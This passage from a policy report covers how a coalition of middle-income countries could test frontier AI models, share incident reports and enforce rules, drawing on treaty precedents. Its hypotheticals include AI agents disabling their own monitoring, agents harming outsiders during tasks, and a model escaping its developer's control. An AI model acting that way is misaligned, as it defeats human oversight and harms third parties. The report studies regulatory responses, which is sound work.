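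Malaysia launched its institute on 28 July 2026 as one of six functions of AI Malaysia, a state company. The institute is meant to research and test AI risks and develop safety standards, but the government was still building it in late November, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Sada El-Balad's *ماليزيا تطرح مشروع قانون لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام مجلس النواب* reports that its remit also includes incident reporting. The office that AI Malaysia replaced was due to receive almost 20 million ringgit ($4.73 million) in 2026, according to TechNode Global. That is about a twentieth of the British institute's budget, and the money had to cover much more than safety.

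The ASEAN AI Safety Network is so far a plan for cooperation, not a laboratory. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as voluntary and non-binding, mandated to share knowledge and coordinate research. The October 2025 declaration that created it left ministers to work out the funding. In January 2026 they agreed to put the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026)), and the US-ASEAN Business Council expected a council of senior officials to direct the network. Six months later, ASEAN's secretary-general said it was still to be "formally established within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*).

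Kenya was the only middle-income country among the ten founding members of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the members agreed to build a shared framework for assessing risks, with principles such as transparency and reproducibility, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. In 2025 members tested models together in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Safeguards often work less well in languages with little training data, so Kenya can contribute language expertise that the UK lacks. But Kenya has no testing institute, and the AI commissioner's office that might house one exists only in the stalled bill.

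None of the six African and Latin American countries in Schwab and colleagues' survey appears to have a national evaluation institute. There is some academic work, such as the University of Cape Town's hub on AI safety, peace and security, but a university, like most national institutes, can't require a developer to hand over a model. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the survey with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. Malaysia's digital minister argued at a panel in February that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)).

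### One institute, a network or outside evaluators

A coalition could put its testers in one pooled institute, divide the tasks between national bodies, or pay outside evaluators.

A pooled institute makes the best use of scarce specialists and simplifies negotiations with developers. If five countries each wanted access to models from eight developers, they would need 40 agreements, while a pooled institute would need eight. But the members would have to agree on a host, a director and a budget, and the host government could obstruct a test it found inconvenient by refusing a visa or cutting funds.

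A network lets countries start with the capacity they have. South-East Asian countries already divide some of the work. According to BIIA, an industry association, Singapore's institute assesses advanced models, while Thailand's centre concentrates on training, risk testing and governance playbooks. Among the five drafting countries, India could test models' hacking abilities, Brazil's public health laboratories could study biological risks, Malaysia could monitor data centres, and Kenya could test safeguards in African languages. But nobody would cover biology if Brazil cut its team.

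Outside evaluators could start soonest. METR and Apollo Research, two non-governmental organisations, already test frontier models before release, and the EU's AI Office has hired METR to help assess loss of control. However, developers grant this pre-release access voluntarily. Schwab and colleagues note that evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of getting days instead of weeks to run a test. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access also has a reason not to offend it.

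| Design | Likely start | Cost to the coalition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled institute | 18 to 24 months | About $15 million a year, as estimated below | Members must agree on a host and keep paying |
| Network | 6 to 12 months where staff exist | Each member pays its own team, with some duplication | One inactive member leaves a gap |
| Outside evaluators | A few months | About $6 million a year for 12 models, if each test costs $500,000 | Access depends on developers |

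The coalition could use outside evaluators in 2027 and require them to train officials from each member. Those officials could then form the core of a pooled institute before the national laws in the sample plan take effect at the end of 2028. Each national regulator would need to accept the institute's reports as evidence, because the institute would have no power to stop a release.

### What a small institute would cost

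The estimate below is for a 40-person institute in rented offices in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi. The prices are assumptions for planning, and staff costs include taxes and pensions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 25 people at $180,000 | $4.50 million |
| Investigators and data analysts | 8 people at $120,000 | $0.96 million |
| Lawyers, security and administration | 7 people at $80,000 | $0.56 million |
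| Running the models | 12 models, 500 tasks each, 10 attempts per task, $50 per attempt | $3.00 million |
| One human uplift trial | 2,000 volunteers at $500 | $1.00 million |
| Offices and isolated test network | Fixed rental and maintenance contract | $1.50 million |
| Outside specialists, such as virologists | 1,000 days at $1,000 | $1.00 million |
| Travel | 250 trips at $2,000 | $0.50 million |
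| Reserve | 15 percent of the above | $1.95 million |
| **Total** | | **$14.97 million** |

This is about a sixth of the British institute's 2025 budget. If each evaluation took four people six weeks, twelve would take 288 person-weeks. The technical staff would have about 1,100 person-weeks a year, leaving roughly three-quarters of their time for designing tests, checking developers' results and helping investigators. The twelve models would probably include the most capable ones, though not every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

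The total depends most on the price of each attempt. An AI agent working for hours on a hard task can use a lot of computing power, and at $200 per attempt the total would rise to about $25 million. Staff pay is the other uncertainty. A generous salary in Nairobi is still far below what a frontier developer offers, so the institute would lose some of its best people. Doubling the cost of technical staff would bring the total to about $20 million.

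If the five drafting countries split the original $15 million in proportion to GDP at market exchange rates, India would pay about $7 million and Malaysia about $0.9 million. India's share would be around 6 percent of this year's IndiaAI Mission budget. The amounts are affordable, but India might expect to choose the director because it would pay nearly half the total. Equal votes on the institute's board and a rule that no government can veto a test would help protect the other members.

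### Getting access to the models

A developer may refuse a foreign tester because it fears losing trade secrets or because its own government won't allow access. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a Kenyan tester would have been denied access even if Anthropic had wanted to help.

Some governments have obtained companies' cooperation by agreement. Singapore signed a memorandum on AI safety and security with Microsoft in June (Lee 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*) and another with Anthropic in October. Under the second, Anthropic pledged technical exchanges on evaluating its models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. These exchanges are useful, but they give Singapore much less than a right to test a particular model before release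 would. Singapore also has two unusual advantages that Kenya lacks. It ranks second among 121 countries in Claude use relative to population, and its sovereign wealth fund is a major investor in Anthropic. India, where Anthropic has an office, could probably get a similar agreement and should ask for it to name the pooled institute as a tester.

Purchase contracts can secure firmer rights. Japan's 2026 rules for government purchases of generative AI require checks before release and after a major update. The coalition's ministries could all use the same contract clause. It would give the institute 30 working days to test each new model, access to a version without safeguards, complete logs, and the right to publish results after removing dangerous details. The clause would have force only where the government was a valuable customer, and it would normally cover only the product on sale.

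A developer may use its strongest models internally for months before selling them, or may never sell them. As a condition of a licence to sell AI in their markets, members could require a company to disclose the frontier models it uses internally and allow tests of them at its own offices, on machines that never leave the building. At a minimum, the company could send the institute the summaries of internal risks that California already requires from large developers. These would take almost no extra work to prepare, but the institute would be relying on the developer's own account. If the company refused, enforcement would depend on the penalties in national law.

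The EU's AI Office could help because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A coalition could therefore seek an agreement with three parts:

- copies of developers' safety reports, under a confidentiality arrangement
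- places for the institute's specialists among the experts the Office appoints
- a contact point that must respond when the coalition reports a dangerous incident

Schwab and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Iradukunda, in which a country records incidents using the categories in the EU's code of practice and shares the records with the Office. The Office could then order a developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, which the country couldn't do alone. Iradukunda warns that the richer partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda and methods, and that the Office has too few resources for its own work. The Office may be slow to investigate an incident in Mombasa, and its authority over models that companies use only internally is uncertain.

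### A shared incident database

Incident reporting may be easier to agree on than access. In September, a Singaporean minister named evaluation and incident reporting as areas of common ground (Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). At the February panel, the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggested that the group's common reporting framework could grow into an international response centre. The framework proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. The coalition should start from those so that companies don't have to fill in a separate form.

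Malaysia's planned AI law would use incident reports to look for patterns within the country, but some patterns appear only when countries combine their reports. Suppose each of the five drafting countries normally receives one report every three months of an AI agent disabling its own monitoring. In one quarter, each receives three. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, a single country would see three or more by chance about 8 percent of the time, so its regulator might reasonably do nothing. The shared office would see 15 reports where it expected five, which would happen by chance less than once in 4,000 quarters.

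The office would then have to find out what the cases had in common. A Brazilian bank's assistant and a Kenyan farming app can have different names and owners but run on the same model, so each report should identify the model and its exact version. It should also list the agent's tools and permissions. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list and another that gave away a Canadian seller's home address. A gym and a privacy regulator would classify these incidents differently, but in both, an agent harmed an outsider while doing what its user asked. Investigators could test whether other agents do the same.

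Eight investigators and analysts could manage the workload at first. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, which is few enough for them to read. Mandatory reports and near misses would add far more, so the office would need to sort incidents by severity.

Companies will worry that their reports could reach competitors or hackers. The office could keep full records for its investigators and send members a shorter version without trade secrets or instructions for repeating an attack. It would also have to account for differences in reporting between countries. If Brazil sent ten times as many reports as Indonesia, the reason might be a dangerous product, more users or a more responsive regulator.

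## Enforcing the rule against AI companies

If the coalition's institute tests a model and finds that its uplift exceeds the treaty's limit, the institute cannot stop the release, so each member government has to act under its own laws. A government could decline to renew a contract or order internet providers to block the service. Most of the available tools can only change where a developer sells its models, though some can change how it trains them.

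### Six tools, from mildest to most severe

| Tool | Who acts, and under what power | Speed | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Ministries, through their own contracts | Weeks to months, at the next tender or renewal | Indirect, and only if governments are large customers |
| Orders by sector supervisors | Central banks and other regulators, under licensing laws | Days to months | None directly, because the order applies to users of the model |
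| Data-centre licences | A digital or energy ministry, usually under a new statute | Immediate at a working site | Direct, if the developer trains there |
| Fines on local subsidiaries | Consumer, competition, data-protection or AI authorities | Often years, with appeals | Indirect, if paying costs more than changing the model |
| Market-access conditions | The AI authority, under the law that implements the treaty | Before release, once the law is in force | Indirect but strong, if the model itself has to pass a test |
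| Blocking | A court or communications regulator | Days | Indirect, if the company changes the model to get back in |

Purchasing is the easiest place to start because a ministry can usually put a condition in its own contracts without a new statute. Schwab and colleagues describe the policy writer Anton Leicht's distinction between conditions that specify the evidence a supplier must produce, wherever it built the model, and conditions that favour domestic suppliers. They found no examples of the second kind in their survey. A coalition should require only evidence, which an American or Chinese supplier can provide as easily as an Indian one.

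Sector supervisors have more power over the firms they license. The Central Bank of the UAE's 2026 guidance on AI is formally soft law, but Schwab and colleagues report that a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A central bank with similar powers could tell banks within days to stop using a model that had failed a test. It would still need grounds under banking law, and it might have none if the model could help someone build a weapon but worked well as a bank's assistant.

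A data-centre licence is the only one of the six measures that can stop a training run directly. Malaysia's planned bill, for example, could bar operators from hosting a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations until the developer has filed its risk assessment. But the licence binds the operator, who may not know what a tenant is running, and the developer can train in another country.

Fines work only if the company has something in the country to lose, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or payments from local customers. Frontier developers have no office in many of the countries where their models are used, so the implementing law should require them to appoint a local legal representative before they can sell there.

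Market-access conditions come closest to the treaty's purpose because a company has to meet them before it releases a model. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that middle powers should require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. If a model fails because it provides too much information about making pathogens, the developer may have to retrain it or add safeguards, since changing the sales contract wouldn't help.

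Blocking takes effect quickly, but some people and companies can get around it. An order against a chatbot's website and app doesn't stop a local company from using the same model through a foreign cloud service. People can also use a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. When Brazil blocked X, a court threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to reach it 50,000 reais a day.

A regulator doesn't have to use the tools in this order. If a model had begun hacking into hospital computer systems, the regulator could skip purchasing restrictions and block the model immediately. The implementing law could allow an emergency block of, say, 14 days and require a court to approve any extension.

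### What happened in Brazil, Nigeria and South-East Asia

Brazil's block of X shows how a country can make a company obey orders it has ignored. Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended X on 30 August 2024, in a dispute over accounts that the Supreme Court had ordered it to remove. PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X after compliance* reports that the suspension was to last until X had obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative.

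X complied in stages. In late September it named a lawyer as its representative and began to block the accounts, according to Paraguassu, Romani and Araujo in *Musk's X gets OK to resume service in Brazil*. By the end of the month only proof of payment was missing, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Latin Times' *Brazil lifts X ban after Elon Musk pays fines* reports that X then paid 28.6 million reais ($5.2 million), and that on 8 October Moraes gave the telecommunications agency 24 hours to restore the service. The ban had shut X out of its biggest market in Latin America (Sahmkow, 2024, *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X after platform complies*) for the last month of a municipal election campaign.

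Nigeria imposed a much larger penalty, but it took years. The FCCPC, the country's competition and consumer regulator, investigated Meta and WhatsApp for 38 months together with the data-protection authority. On 19 July 2024 the FCCPC fined Meta $220 million for violations that included sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation (ABC News, *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million*). Meta appealed and lost. On 25 April 2025 a tribunal gave it 60 days to pay the fine and another $35,000 (Onyekachi, 2025, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*). The extra sum covered investigation costs, and the tribunal cancelled one of the regulator's orders for lack of a legal basis (Pulse Nigeria, 2025, *Nigeria tribunal upholds 220m Meta fine*).

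The case took about four years from the start of the joint investigation to the payment deadline. Meta also warned that it might reconsider its operations in Nigeria, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for 'violations'*. (The $290 million in that title includes penalties from two other Nigerian agencies.) It is unclear whether Meta has paid the $220 million.

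The blocks on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are the closest precedent because they concerned an AI model. Users were making sexualised images of real people with it. Indonesia announced a temporary restriction on 10 January 2026 (Ang 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). Malaysia's communications regulator suspended the service the next day and hired solicitors to begin legal proceedings (The Jakarta Post 2026, *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*). Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines soon blocked it too.

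Malaysia restored access within about two weeks, after X promised more preventive and security measures. Indonesia obtained a written commitment to concrete steps against misuse and kept the right to suspend Grok again, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). RTHK's report is dated 1 February, but ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had listed Indonesia among the countries restoring access by 26 January. Either way, it took three middle-income countries less than a month to get a frontier developer to promise changes.

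These cases show that such governments can act quickly, that their courts will uphold large penalties, and that companies will make concessions to keep a market. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because in each case officials could point to harm that had already happened. Moraes could cite a list of accounts, the FCCPC could cite a privacy policy, and anyone could see Grok's images. A regulator trying to prevent an engineered pandemic would have no victims to point to, only test results that the developer's lawyers would dispute.

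The companies also gave up fairly little. X paid a small fine and hired a lawyer, and the commitments on Grok concerned how people could use it. Retraining a frontier model or cancelling its release would cost far more, so a company might hold out much longer than 39 days. Even 39 days would be too long if the model had already escaped its developer's control.

### Whether one market's rules spread to others

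Blocking an AI product in Indonesia protects people in Kenya only if the company changes the product everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when EU rules cause it. It can happen because other governments copy the law or because companies apply the rules worldwide. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022), published before the AI Act was final, described large American technology companies as particularly likely to apply the rules worldwide if the Act would class their systems as high-risk.

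Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, doubts that companies will apply the EU's AI rules outside the EU as they did its data-protection rules. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, companies rebuilt their storage and consent systems to comply with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, only the paperwork has to differ between markets, and a second set costs little compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where safety requirements may eventually force changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those requirements early enough.

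Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, a research group on AI safety in the Global South, thinks the exception already applies. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that have signed the EU's code of practice will use its safety measures as their worldwide baseline.

The disagreement is partly about which safeguards a company uses. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists examples from the code, including filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages. If a developer removes virology papers before training, the model contains less information about viruses wherever it is used. But a developer can easily stage a release differently in Paris and Nairobi, or use different filters in each city to check users' requests before they reach the model.

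X used both approaches with Grok. In January 2026 it said it had stopped all users from using Grok's account on X to edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. It blocked the generation of such images only where they were illegal. Meta's case also supports Christoph, since the Nigerian authorities accused Meta of treating Nigerians worse than users in countries with similar laws.

Other governments haven't copied the AI Act as widely as they copied the GDPR. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found similar frameworks only in Peru and in drafts from Canada and Brazil, though Viet Nam and Kazakhstan have since passed laws that also sort AI by risk. It is harder to say whether companies have changed their behaviour. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* called it too soon to measure the Act's worldwide influence. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (September 2026)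 said many of the issues that matter most to providers were still unclear.

The coalition's institute could test part of the question itself by sending the same 500 dangerous requests to a model from accounts in Paris and Nairobi. If the model answered 10 in Paris and 45 in Nairobi, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and Kenya's regulator would have good grounds to demand the safeguards used in Europe.

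Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that companies will prepare one package of documents for all countries if it costs less than preparing a separate one for each. The EU could help make a single package cheaper by requiring a standard summary of every evaluation, covering the model version, the testers' access, methods and statistics, and the hazards they examined. Kenya could then accept the summary or ask for more information without repeating the tests.

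### Comply, risk the fine or leave

This example uses invented figures because developers don't publish their profits by country. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue makes a profit of $15 million a year in each of ten middle-income countries. Complying with the coalition's rule costs it $60 million a year for tests, safeguards and delayed releases, however many countries require it. Local paperwork costs another $1 million per country. A regulator that proves a breach fines the developer $100 million, a quarter of the maximum under a cap of 2 percent of worldwide revenue.

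| Result for the developer, $ million a year | One country, 5% chance of a fine | One country, 20% chance | Ten countries together, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 15 − 61 = −46 | 15 − 61 = −46 | 150 − 70 = 80 |
| Break the rule | 15 − 5 = 10 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 150 − 200 = −50 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Break the rule | Leave | Comply |

One country of this size can't make the developer comply by enforcing its rule more strictly. If the chance of a fine rises from 5 to 20 percent, the developer leaves the market instead of complying, and a larger fine would have the same effect. Complying becomes better for the developer than leaving only when at least five such countries require the same thing, because its combined profit from them then covers the $60 million cost of complying. A single large market such as India might be enough on its own.

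The last column assumes that all ten countries fine the developer based on one finding. If they shared a single fine of $100 million, the expected cost would be only $20 million, and the developer would still expect to gain $130 million by breaking the rule. The treaty therefore has to state whether each member can impose its own fine. Developers would argue that ten fines punish them ten times for one act, and some courts might agree. The drafters could address this objection by setting one large fine and dividing the money among the members.

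It also assumes that the countries can collect fines. If the developer has no assets in any of them, they can only shut it out for a year, which would lose it $150 million. A 20 percent chance of that has an expected cost of $30 million, so breaking the rule is worth $120 million, compared with $80 million for complying. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 47 percent for complying to be worth more. Alternatively, each country could require a returnable deposit of a little over $20 million before granting a licence, and keep it if the developer broke the rule. Complying would then be worth more even with a 20 percent chance of being caught, because the developer would risk losing the deposits as well as a year's sales.

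Copying the EU's tests would make complying more profitable than breaking the rule, even in a country acting alone. If the developer already does the $60 million of work for Europe, complying in Kenya costs only another $1 million. The developer would make $14 million there by complying, compared with $10 million on average by breaking the rule and risking a 5 percent chance of a fine. If Kenya wrote different tests, the figures in the first column would apply again.

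The calculation leaves out the harm to the country if the developer left. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* argues that fines and audits work badly against companies that a market depends on, and reports that three American companies hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. A government whose banks and hospitals all used one developer's model would hesitate to block it, and the developer would know that. Members could reduce the problem by requiring vital services to have a second supplier ready. Companies can also share their gains with a government that keeps its rules weak. *AI regulation* includes this form of regulatory capture in its model of competition between jurisdictions. In the example, the developer would be $70 million a year better off without the rule, and could spend part of that on a data centre for a member willing to drop it.

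### Passing evidence to the EU AI Office

The EU has powers that the coalition's members lack. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to examine a model and order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission alone could fine the imaginary developer up to $600 million.

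Suppose the coalition's shared office had received the 15 reports of AI agents disabling their own monitoring, and its investigators had traced most of them to one model. They could send the AI Office a file with the exact model version, the logs, the steps to reproduce the behaviour and the code of practice's category for the harm. They would also need to show that the developer sells the same version in Europe, because the Act addresses risks to the EU. If the file followed the standard summary that Christoph recommends, European officials could check it much faster.

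A foreign government has no formal right to make the Office open a case, but it has other routes under the Act. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, so the coalition could give the panel the same file. A company that builds products on someone else's model can file a complaint about the model's developer, so a Brazilian software company that sells such products in Portugal might be able to complain even though Brazil's government could not.

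The Office would probably first ask the developer for documents, then evaluate the model if the answers were inadequate. This could take months, and the Office can decide not to act. It also cannot act against older models until their grace period ends in August 2027.

An EU order to withdraw a model applies only in the EU, so the developer could keep selling it in Kenya. Members should write into their own laws that an EU restriction on safety grounds automatically suspends the model's licence in their countries, unless the national authority decides otherwise within, say, ten days. In the ten-country example, the developer would then lose eleven markets after one EU decision, and small regulators wouldn't have to prove the danger again.

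### Internal models and released weights

Tools that work through sales depend on the company wanting to sell something. The prototype in OpenAI's July test was never going to be sold, so threatening to keep it out of Brazil would have had no effect. The EU code of practice's commitments on serious incidents apply throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the code is voluntary.

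The coalition would gain some leverage by making disclosure of internal models a condition of a licence, but how much depends on what it asks for. In the ten-country example, the developer makes $80 million a year by complying. If disclosing its internal models cost $5 million, it would probably agree. But if an internal model sped up research worth $500 million a year, the developer would leave all ten markets rather than give up the model. The coalition can therefore use market rules to get information about internal models much more easily than to stop a company from using them.

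Checking the information is another problem, because outsiders can't see a model that runs only on the developer's machines, though employees can. California's law protects whistleblowers at AI developers, and the coalition could set up a confidential channel for them. But it would depend on Californian courts to protect an engineer in San Francisco from dismissal.

The coalition has to act before a developer releases a model's weights openly, because a recall can remove the files from the developer's website but not from the computers of people who have downloaded them. A fine wouldn't recover those copies either, though it might discourage the next release. The EU exempts free and open-source models from the code's basic transparency measures, but interface, a European think tank, notes that the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Before publication, a regulator can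 test such a model and forbid its release.

Members could still order data centres and cloud companies within their borders to stop running the model, and prosecute people who removed its safeguards to prepare an attack. Neither measure would stop someone from running a copy at home or in a country outside the coalition.

A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn nothing in Kenya or Brazil, so it would have no profit to lose there and perhaps no assets to seize. It could then ignore the coalition and avoid the $60 million cost of complying without losing any money. Only a government with power over the developer at home could change that incentive.

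## Winning commitments from states outside the coalition

A treaty among India, Brazil and Kenya can't bind the United States or China without their consent. Weaker states have faced the same problem over nuclear weapons, toxic waste, modified crops and drug patents. Between 1967 and 2017 they secured five agreements aimed at stronger states. They won real concessions through some of these, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the most ambitious one.

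### Protocols for outside powers: Tlatelolco

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the superpowers came close to a war that could have devastated countries with no part in the dispute. The day after the Soviet leader agreed to withdraw the missiles, Brazil renewed its proposal for a Latin America free of nuclear weapons. Mexico took the lead in 1963, and governments negotiated from November 1964 to February 1967. By the time the talks began, a coup had brought Brazil's army to power. According to Serrano's *Common Security in Latin America* (1992), the new government wanted freedom to develop nuclear technology and set demanding conditions to slow the talks.

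Brazil's main demand was that the treaty bind nobody until every Latin American state, every outside power with territory in the region and every nuclear power had joined, according to the Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* (2017). Mexico thought this unrealistic and wanted each country to start when it was ready. The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967) satisfied both countries. Article 28 lists conditions much like Brazil's but lets any state waive them, either when it ratifies or later. Mexico waived them when it ratified in 1967, so the treaty bound it immediately. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver, and the treaty didn't bind it until 1994. Once eleven states had waived the conditions, they could set up an agency, OPANAL, to oversee the treaty.

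The waiver let the treaty take effect more than three decades sooner. Under Brazil's rule, it could not have started before October 2002, when Cuba became the last country in the region to ratify. With the waiver, it was in force for 17 states by 1975. The drawback was that Brazil could present itself as a supporter for 26 years without accepting any of the duties.

Only states in the region can join the Treaty of Tlatelolco itself. Britain and the United States didn't want a UN resolution to define their obligations, and Serrano reports that they suggested separate protocols instead. Protocol I is for outside states with territories in the zone, such as France with Martinique, which promise to keep nuclear weapons out of those territories. Protocol II is for the nuclear powers, which promise to respect the zone, not to help anyone violate the treaty there, and not to use or threaten to use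 nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Each protocol binds a state from the day it deposits its ratification, whatever the others do. The dates below come from NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*.

| State | Ratified Protocol I | Ratified Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | December 1969 | December 1969 |
| United States | November 1981 | May 1971 |
| Netherlands | July 1971 | Not a nuclear power |
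| France | August 1992 | March 1974 |
| China | No territory in the zone | June 1974 |
| Soviet Union | No territory in the zone | January 1979 |

The outside powers gave up little. The United States could still defend the region with missiles based at home, and the zone would help keep Soviet missiles out. As the United States wanted, the treaty doesn't mention the transit of nuclear weapons, so each member decides whether to let a foreign ship carry them through its waters. A UN adviser had warned that nobody could police transit by submarine or aircraft, and that unrealistic clauses would weaken the treaty. The American embassy in Mexico reported that the result was the best compromise Washington could have expected.

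Small, separate promises also attracted governments that rejected larger ones. France and China ratified Protocol II while still refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the protocol was China's first nuclear arms control agreement. That left the Soviet Union as the only one of the five nuclear powers outside the protocol, which Serrano thought increased the pressure on it to join.

Enforcement was much weaker. The protocols don't apply the treaty's special inspections to the outside powers, and Britain had said during the talks that it wouldn't let anyone inspect its ships or aircraft. In 1982, during the Falklands war, Argentina accused Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the zone. Serrano concludes that nuclear weapons around the islands would have broken Protocol I, because Britain had extended its commitment to the islands. Whether they would have broken Protocol II was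 less clear, because Argentina hadn't ratified the treaty. OPANAL only expressed concern. Britain admitted in 2003 that some of its ships had carried nuclear depth charges.

Four of the five nuclear powers (France, Russia, Britain and the United States) also attached declarations on how they interpret their promises. In February 2026, OPANAL (2026) again asked them to revise or withdraw these declarations. The Russian Mission to the UN maintains that Russia's reservations only provide clarity.

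No Latin American country has built a nuclear weapon, but the treaty was not the only reason. Brazil began a secret military nuclear programme in the mid-1970s, when the treaty didn't yet bind it, and many observers thought Argentina could soon build a bomb. The two countries moved away from these ambitions after civilian governments returned in the 1980s, and they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites in 1991. The treaty gave them a regional rule to accept once they had changed their minds.

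### Rules at the border: Bamako and Cartagena

In the 1980s companies from rich countries cut their disposal costs by shipping toxic waste to Africa. The 1989 Basel Convention, a global treaty, allowed this if the importing government consented. African states wanted a complete ban, and in January 1991 they adopted one in the *Bamako Convention on the Ban of the Import into Africa*. It is stricter than Basel in other ways too. According to ECOLEX, a database of environmental law, it covers radioactive waste and substances that governments have banned for health or environmental reasons.

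The Bamako Convention's ban on waste imports binds only the African states that have joined, according to Capacity4dev, a European Commission website. The Basel Convention partly fills this gap by requiring its members to block waste exports to any member that has banned imports and notified the others. If Senegal bans imports and sends that notice, Italy must stop its companies from shipping waste there, even though Italy can't join the Bamako Convention. A weaker state's own law can thus trigger a duty that stronger states have already accepted.

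In 1995 Basel's members went further and adopted an amendment forbidding exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to all others. The EU applied the ban from 1998, but the amendment didn't enter into force until December 2019, and the United States has never ratified the Basel Convention. African governments were also slow to ratify the amendment. At one of their conferences, Bamako's members urged each other to do so "as a matter of urgency", according to InforMEA, a UN treaty portal.

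The Bamako Convention took effect in April 1998, after its tenth ratification, but its members held their first conference only in 2013. In 2006, when Côte d'Ivoire was already a member, a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura unloaded toxic waste in Abidjan, and a local contractor dumped it around the city. More than 100,000 people sought medical help. Ngounou (2020), in *Africa*, wrote that the convention was "not really applied" 22 years after it took effect. In February 2020, its members agreed on a common scale for their contributions, according to Tribune Online's *Parties to Bamako Convention reaffirm commitment to protect Africa*. Kenya signed in 2003 but ratified the convention more than 30 years after its adoption, according to Talk Africa.

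An import ban needs port officials who can tell plastic scrap from toxic waste. *Why Africa's Own Treaty May Be the Key*, by GAIA, a group that campaigns against waste incineration, cites Italian waste dumped in Tunisia as a recent failure. Italy took most of that waste back in 2022, so even a badly enforced ban can help once someone finds the shipment.

The Cartagena Protocol lets countries decide whether to import living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, instead of banning the imports outright. In the late 1990s most developing countries wanted the right to refuse these organisms before they arrived, and about 130 of them formed the Like-Minded Group. Their main opponents were the exporters in the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay), according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

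According to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), delegates had settled none of the basic issues before they met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, and the meeting failed. Third World Network, a group that supported the developing countries, reports that Europe's commitment grew over the following months, largely because of public pressure at home. With the EU on their side, the developing countries were asking exporters to accept rules that would cover a rich market as well as poor ones. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force in September 2003.

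Its main procedure is advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a modified organism intended for release into the environment, the exporter must notify the importing country and describe the organism and its risks. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and normally 270 days to decide, and a failure to reply doesn't count as consent. The country can refuse the shipment even if the scientific evidence is uncertain.

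The developing countries gave up a good deal to get this. Genetically modified maize or soya for food, animal feed or processing goes through a simpler procedure, in which governments publish their approvals in a shared database and importing countries decide under their own laws. This is close to the position of the United States, which had argued that prior consent should cover only seeds, according to SourceWatch's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. GRAIN, a campaign group for small farmers, reports that the Like-Minded Group had already weakened its position considerably but refused to leave commodities out altogether. Governments disagreed so strongly about liability for damage that they left it to a later protocol, adopted in 2010.

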